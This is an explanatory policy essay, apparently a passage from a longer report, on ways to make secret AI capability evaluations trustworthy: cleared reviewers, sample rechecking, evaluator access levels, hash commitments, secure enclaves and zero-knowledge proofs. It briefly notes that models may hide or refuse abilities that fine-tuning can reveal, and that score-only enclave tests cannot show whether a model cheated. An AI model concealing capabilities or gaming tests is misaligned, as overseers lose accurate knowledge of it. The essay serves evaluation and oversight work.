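This arrangement helps people who distrust companies, because an official has read the full report, but it doesn't help people who distrust the official. The EU's Code of Practice is similar, except that the company writes the public summary. The US government could collect the details but has mostly stopped writing the summaries.

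### Reviewers with clearances

People who distrust officials might believe an outside expert who has seen the secret material. The five outsiders who reviewed Skipjack, the secret cipher in the Clipper chip, were right about the cipher but didn't examine the part of Clipper that failed. Reviewers of an AI test would therefore need to see the threat description and how answers are scored, as well as the questions.

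Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that the Defense Department designate some federally funded research and development centres to assess the standards behind the classified benchmark. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, are independently run organisations that work mainly for a government sponsor. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision about each model. Liu compares this with FedRAMP, the American programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service before an agency authorises it.

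The extra step would take time and money, but Liu thinks this is manageable because these centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and Pentagon contracts. Their agreements also restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

These centres depend on money from the Pentagon, however, which includes the NSA, so a centre that publicly embarrassed the NSA might worry about its next contract. A different sponsor would help. A separate proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, calls for a new research centre under the Commerce Department, which could do this work at a greater distance from the intelligence agencies.

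Private assessors would be another option, and OpenAI's blueprint for AI governance relies on them. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, objects in a marked-up copy of the blueprint that a private assessment industry would have to be built from scratch. It thinks a government-run system could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier companies to assess.

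Liu also proposes public criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models. NIST would consult the NSA and the federal cyber-defence agency, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A small water company could check whether it qualified as an operator of critical infrastructure. The NSA could keep its benchmark secret because the criteria would not depend on how a model scored.

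### Rechecking twenty results

Reviewers can check for careless marking by re-marking a small random sample of a test's answers. Suppose the agency has marked several thousand answers and got 10% of the marks wrong. If a reviewer picks 20 answers at random, each has a 90% chance of having been marked correctly. The chance that all 20 were marked correctly is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the reviewer has about an 88% chance of finding at least one error.

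Rarer errors need larger samples:

| Share of marks that are wrong | Recheck 20 | Recheck 60 | Recheck 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 95% |

The reviewer has to choose the sample, because an agency that chose it could leave out the doubtful cases. Random checks are better at catching carelessness than fraud. If an official changed three marks out of 1,000 to push a model below the threshold, a sample of 20 would include one of them only about 6% of the time. A reviewer who suspects this should look at how close the score is to the threshold, and recheck every answer if a few marks could have changed the outcome.

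Even if reviewers find errors, the agency could classify their review. The agency and its reviewers could therefore agree beforehand on a few questions that the reviewers may answer in public, such as whether they saw every test item and whether the marking followed the published method. The reviewers could answer "no" to either question without revealing anything about biology.

### How much of the model an evaluator can see

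An outside expert can also test the model directly, if the developer allows it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides such access into three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | When it might be suitable |
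|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts and read the answers and reasoning, including from versions without safeguards | Basic facts about training topics, internal tests and safeguards | At least 20 working days | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Train the model further and see how likely it was to choose each word | Detailed test methods and settings | At least 20 working days | Large jumps in ability |
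| AL3, "white-box" | Inspect and alter the model's internal calculations | Full internal reports, transcripts and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days | Models whose release depends on the result |

Deeper access helps evaluators find abilities that ordinary prompts miss. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of choosing the right answer to a multiple-choice question. An evaluator at AL1 who asks ten times has about an 82% chance of never seeing that answer, while an evaluator at AL2 can read the 2% probability directly. Further training can also bring out an ability that the model normally refuses to use or seems to lack.

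The developer's risk grows with each level of access. Evaluators can use word probabilities to work out the model's size and parts of its design, and deeper access might let them reconstruct some of the weights. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the model on their own computers and letting evaluators work through a controlled connection.

The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access but defines the term only loosely. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 matches what the Code calls best practice, AL2 matches the state of the art, and AL3 goes beyond it. They believe companies could already provide AL2. When they wrote in January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model. Some evaluators also had far less time than the table suggests, such as the outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, who had about a week.

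The levels describe what an evaluator can do, but they don't cover whether evaluators can publish their findings. An expert with AL3 access and a strict confidentiality agreement may know a lot about a model but be unable to warn anyone except its developer.

### Sealing the test in advance

An agency can prove that it didn't change a secret test without showing the test to anyone. It uses a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single comma produces a completely different code, and it is practically impossible to make another file with the same code.

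Before testing a model, the agency would put the questions, answers, marking rules and threshold in a file and publish the file's hash. After the test, it could give the file to auditors or release it publicly after a delay, for example five years. Anyone with the file could then calculate its hash and compare it with the published one. If the two matched, the agency couldn't have changed the threshold during the test to fail a company it disliked.

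Before publishing the file's hash, the agency should add a long random number to the file and keep that number secret until the opening. Otherwise, if the file contained only the words "The threshold is 60%", anyone could calculate the hash of that sentence for every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

Sealing each question separately also helps, because auditors could then open 20 of the 200 at random and leave the other 180 usable for the next model.

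An agency could cheat by sealing ten files with thresholds from 50% to 95% and later opening the most convenient one. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that one AI company did something similar with scores, trying 27 private versions of its models on a popular ranking site and publishing the best result. A public list with exactly one sealed file for each test would stop an agency from choosing afterwards.

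Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that calculates hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and records them in a public log with the result. Users can later get proof that an answer came from the model that passed the test, so a company can't have a cautious model tested and then sell a more dangerous one. Researchers have also suggested sealed declarations for arms control. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) cites a proposal for a "cryptographic escrow" that would let states verify treaty declarations step by step.

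The American order doesn't require anything like this, but the NSA could easily publish a hash of its classified threshold. That would address the suspicion that officials might move the threshold to suit a particular company, but it wouldn't show that the threshold was sensible.

### A second government

People may find a result more believable if officials from two countries have seen the evidence, because the officials answer to different governments. In the joint report on Kimi K3, British testers could have objected if their American colleagues had exaggerated the Chinese model's weaknesses. Neither side would have had that chance if each had published its own report.

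Joint testing has mostly used material that isn't secret. For classified tests, governments could model visits on the IAEA's confidential missions to nuclear sites. A Canadian team could visit the NSA, since Canada and the United States already share intelligence. A Kenyan team probably couldn't see the questions, but it could check, for example, whether the evaluators have the right training, whether they follow their published method, and whether anybody reviews their marking.

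Such visits would work better if every country reported its tests in the same way. AISI records that members of the International Network thought templates for outside evaluators' reports could be useful, but couldn't agree on how flexible the templates should be.

Peer review works best between friendly governments and is less likely to convince a rival. A Chinese official who doubted an American result would take little reassurance from Britain's agreement.

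### Warheads, dummies and grey film

Arms-control researchers have spent decades studying how to convince a rival without revealing secrets. Suppose a treaty requires a country to dismantle 100 nuclear warheads. Inspectors need to know that the warheads are real, since the country could dismantle dummies and keep the weapons. But the country can't let the inspectors look inside, because they would learn how the warheads work.

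One answer is an *information barrier*, a device that measures the object's radiation but shows the inspectors only a green or red light. Both sides have to trust the device. The inspectors worry that it always shows green, and the host worries that it secretly stores the measurements.

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret, using a physical version of a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a claim is true and tells them nothing else. *ZKPs* (2020) describes a version with film. The inspectors need one warhead that they already accept as genuine. The host prepares two films, each with a negative image of that warhead, and seals them in boxes. The inspectors choose at random which film goes behind the genuine warhead and which behind the object they want to check. Radiation then passes through each object onto its film.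 If the object being checked matches the genuine warhead, the new image on each film cancels out the negative and leaves a uniform grey, so the inspectors learn nothing about the design.

A host with a dummy could cheat by preparing one film with the dummy's negative. That works only if the inspectors put that film behind the dummy, which they do half the time. After ten rounds with new films, the host has a 1 in 1,024 chance of going undetected.

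*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports a working demonstration in which the equipment never measures the sensitive information, so nobody has to protect it afterwards. The method still needs one genuine warhead for comparison, because if that warhead is a dummy, every other dummy will match it. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) tests another way of comparing warheads and also needs an authenticated original.

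AI evaluators have no equivalent of the genuine warhead, because there is no certified safe model to compare a new one with. They can easily check whether two copies of a model are identical, but they need to prove that a model got a particular score on a particular test.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) is fairly optimistic about verifying agreements on AI. Baker thinks that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have handled. Governments would need affordable ways to inspect AI chips without exposing secrets. Baker also recommends that they start with an incomplete verification system that they could extend quickly once there was the political will.

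### A computer that neither side can look into

AI researchers have already built something like an information barrier using a *secure enclave*, a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its working memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. A developer can put its model inside, a tester can add secret questions, and only the result comes out.

Trask and colleagues describe the steps for running a test in an enclave. One side rents the machine, which lets it switch the enclave off but gives it no other privilege. The manufacturer has burned a secret number into the chip, which uses a key derived from that number to sign a hash of the running software. Both sides check the hash against software whose code they can read, then upload the model and the questions in encrypted form. Each side can black out confidential parts of its own program, as long as those parts use only approved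 functions that can't send data out of the enclave. The test runs after both sides approve it. The tester receives the total scores, and the operators shut the enclave down.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that outsiders had tested one of its small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in this way. Two groups took part, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that makes the PySyft software. AVERI, a research institute, used unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts, which Trask and colleagues say were meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses, and the testers couldn't see the model's weights. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and AISI had used only public material,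 including GPT-2, which was then five years old.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), writing for Google DeepMind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that double-blind evaluation is particularly important for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. It would help an agency that doesn't want a developer to see its questions.

The two sides still have to trust somebody. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the cloud company and the chip maker could defeat the protection if they worked together. In this pilot, Google both ran the cloud and owned the model, so Singapore's testers had to trust that Google and its chip suppliers wouldn't work together to read their prompts. They could have reduced the risk by using another company's cloud, but then Google would have had to trust that company with Gemini. Researchers have also found ways to attack such chips, and Schnabl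 and colleagues warn that a single broken enclave could leak both the model and the test.

The cost of running a test inside a sealed environment, or enclave, has fallen quickly. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on a graphics chip without an enclave. Trask and colleagues used a graphics chip with a built-in enclave and cited earlier work that put the extra computing at less than 5%. But both projects used small models and sets of prompts, and a test like Zero Energy would also need its whole network inside the sealed environment. Evaluators who received only total scores couldn't read the transcripts to see whether the model had cheated or a machine had failed.

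An enclave doesn't change the law on classified information. Before the NSA could load its benchmark into a commercial data centre, an official would have to accredit that system and accept the risk of a leak. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind and plans to use what it learns in voluntary standards, which might eventually make that decision easier.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

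A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust a chip maker. The developer would publish a hash, or a similar seal, of its model, then produce a proof that this exact model got the claimed score. Anybody could check the proof without seeing the weights.

*ZKP-FedEval* (Commey, Appiah and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that proves a model's error is below a chosen limit without revealing the error itself. A company could use the same method to prove that its model scored below 60% on a dangerous-capability test while keeping the exact score private. But Commey and colleagues tried the program only on very small models, one of which recognises handwritten digits.

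Researchers have since tried this with large language models. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a version of DeepSeek-V3 that produces such proofs. However, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026) still described the computation required as prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters.

The proofs may also fail to keep the test secret. In the system that *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes, the auditor learns nothing about the model's weights, but the test text is public. That suits a company with a valuable model, but a government with secret test questions would need a proof that hides the questions too.

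Another proposal is to build the checks into the chips that companies use to train models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that such hardware could prove that a developer ran certain automated tests at regular intervals during training. This might one day help the United States and China check each other's private models, which neither can test now. Both countries would first have to trust the hardware, and the United States designs most of the best AI chips.

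### Comparing the designs

| Design | Security risk | Cost | Readiness in late 2026 | What it helps to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public method and threshold, secret questions | Low | Low | In use for unclassified tests | Doubts about unequal rules; results that countries can't compare |
| Full report to officials, public summary | Low, if officials store the reports safely | Low | Partly in use in the EU | Distrust of companies |
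| Cleared reviewers | Moderate, because more people know the secrets | Moderate | Proposed; suitable organisations exist | Distrust of the testing agency at home |
| Sealed commitments | Very low | Almost none | Ready to use; prototype for AI audits | Suspicion that officials changed the test afterwards |
| Peer review and joint testing | Moderate for classified tests | Moderate | In use for unclassified tests | Repeated tests and distrust among allies |
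| Secure enclaves | Depends on the chip and cloud companies | Low for computing, higher for setting up | Piloted on a small model | Refusals by developers and testers to show each other their secrets |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Very low in theory | Very high for large models | Research | Possibly distrust between rivals |

An agency could combine the easiest of these checks now. In January it could publish its method and seal its 200 questions and its threshold. In March it could test the model and let three cleared reviewers recheck 20 answers of their choice. In April it could publish the score with the reviewers' statement, and it could open the sealed questions once they were no longer dangerous. Outsiders would then know that nobody had moved the threshold, and they would have good evidence against widespread marking errors.

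They would know less about whether the questions were good, which depends on the people who wrote and reviewed them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicts that, apart from access, the scarcest resource will be people who can test frontier models properly, since so many of them work for AI companies. A French official might also ask why three Americans should decide. The agency could invite a French reviewer only if the United States were willing to show a French citizen the classified questions.
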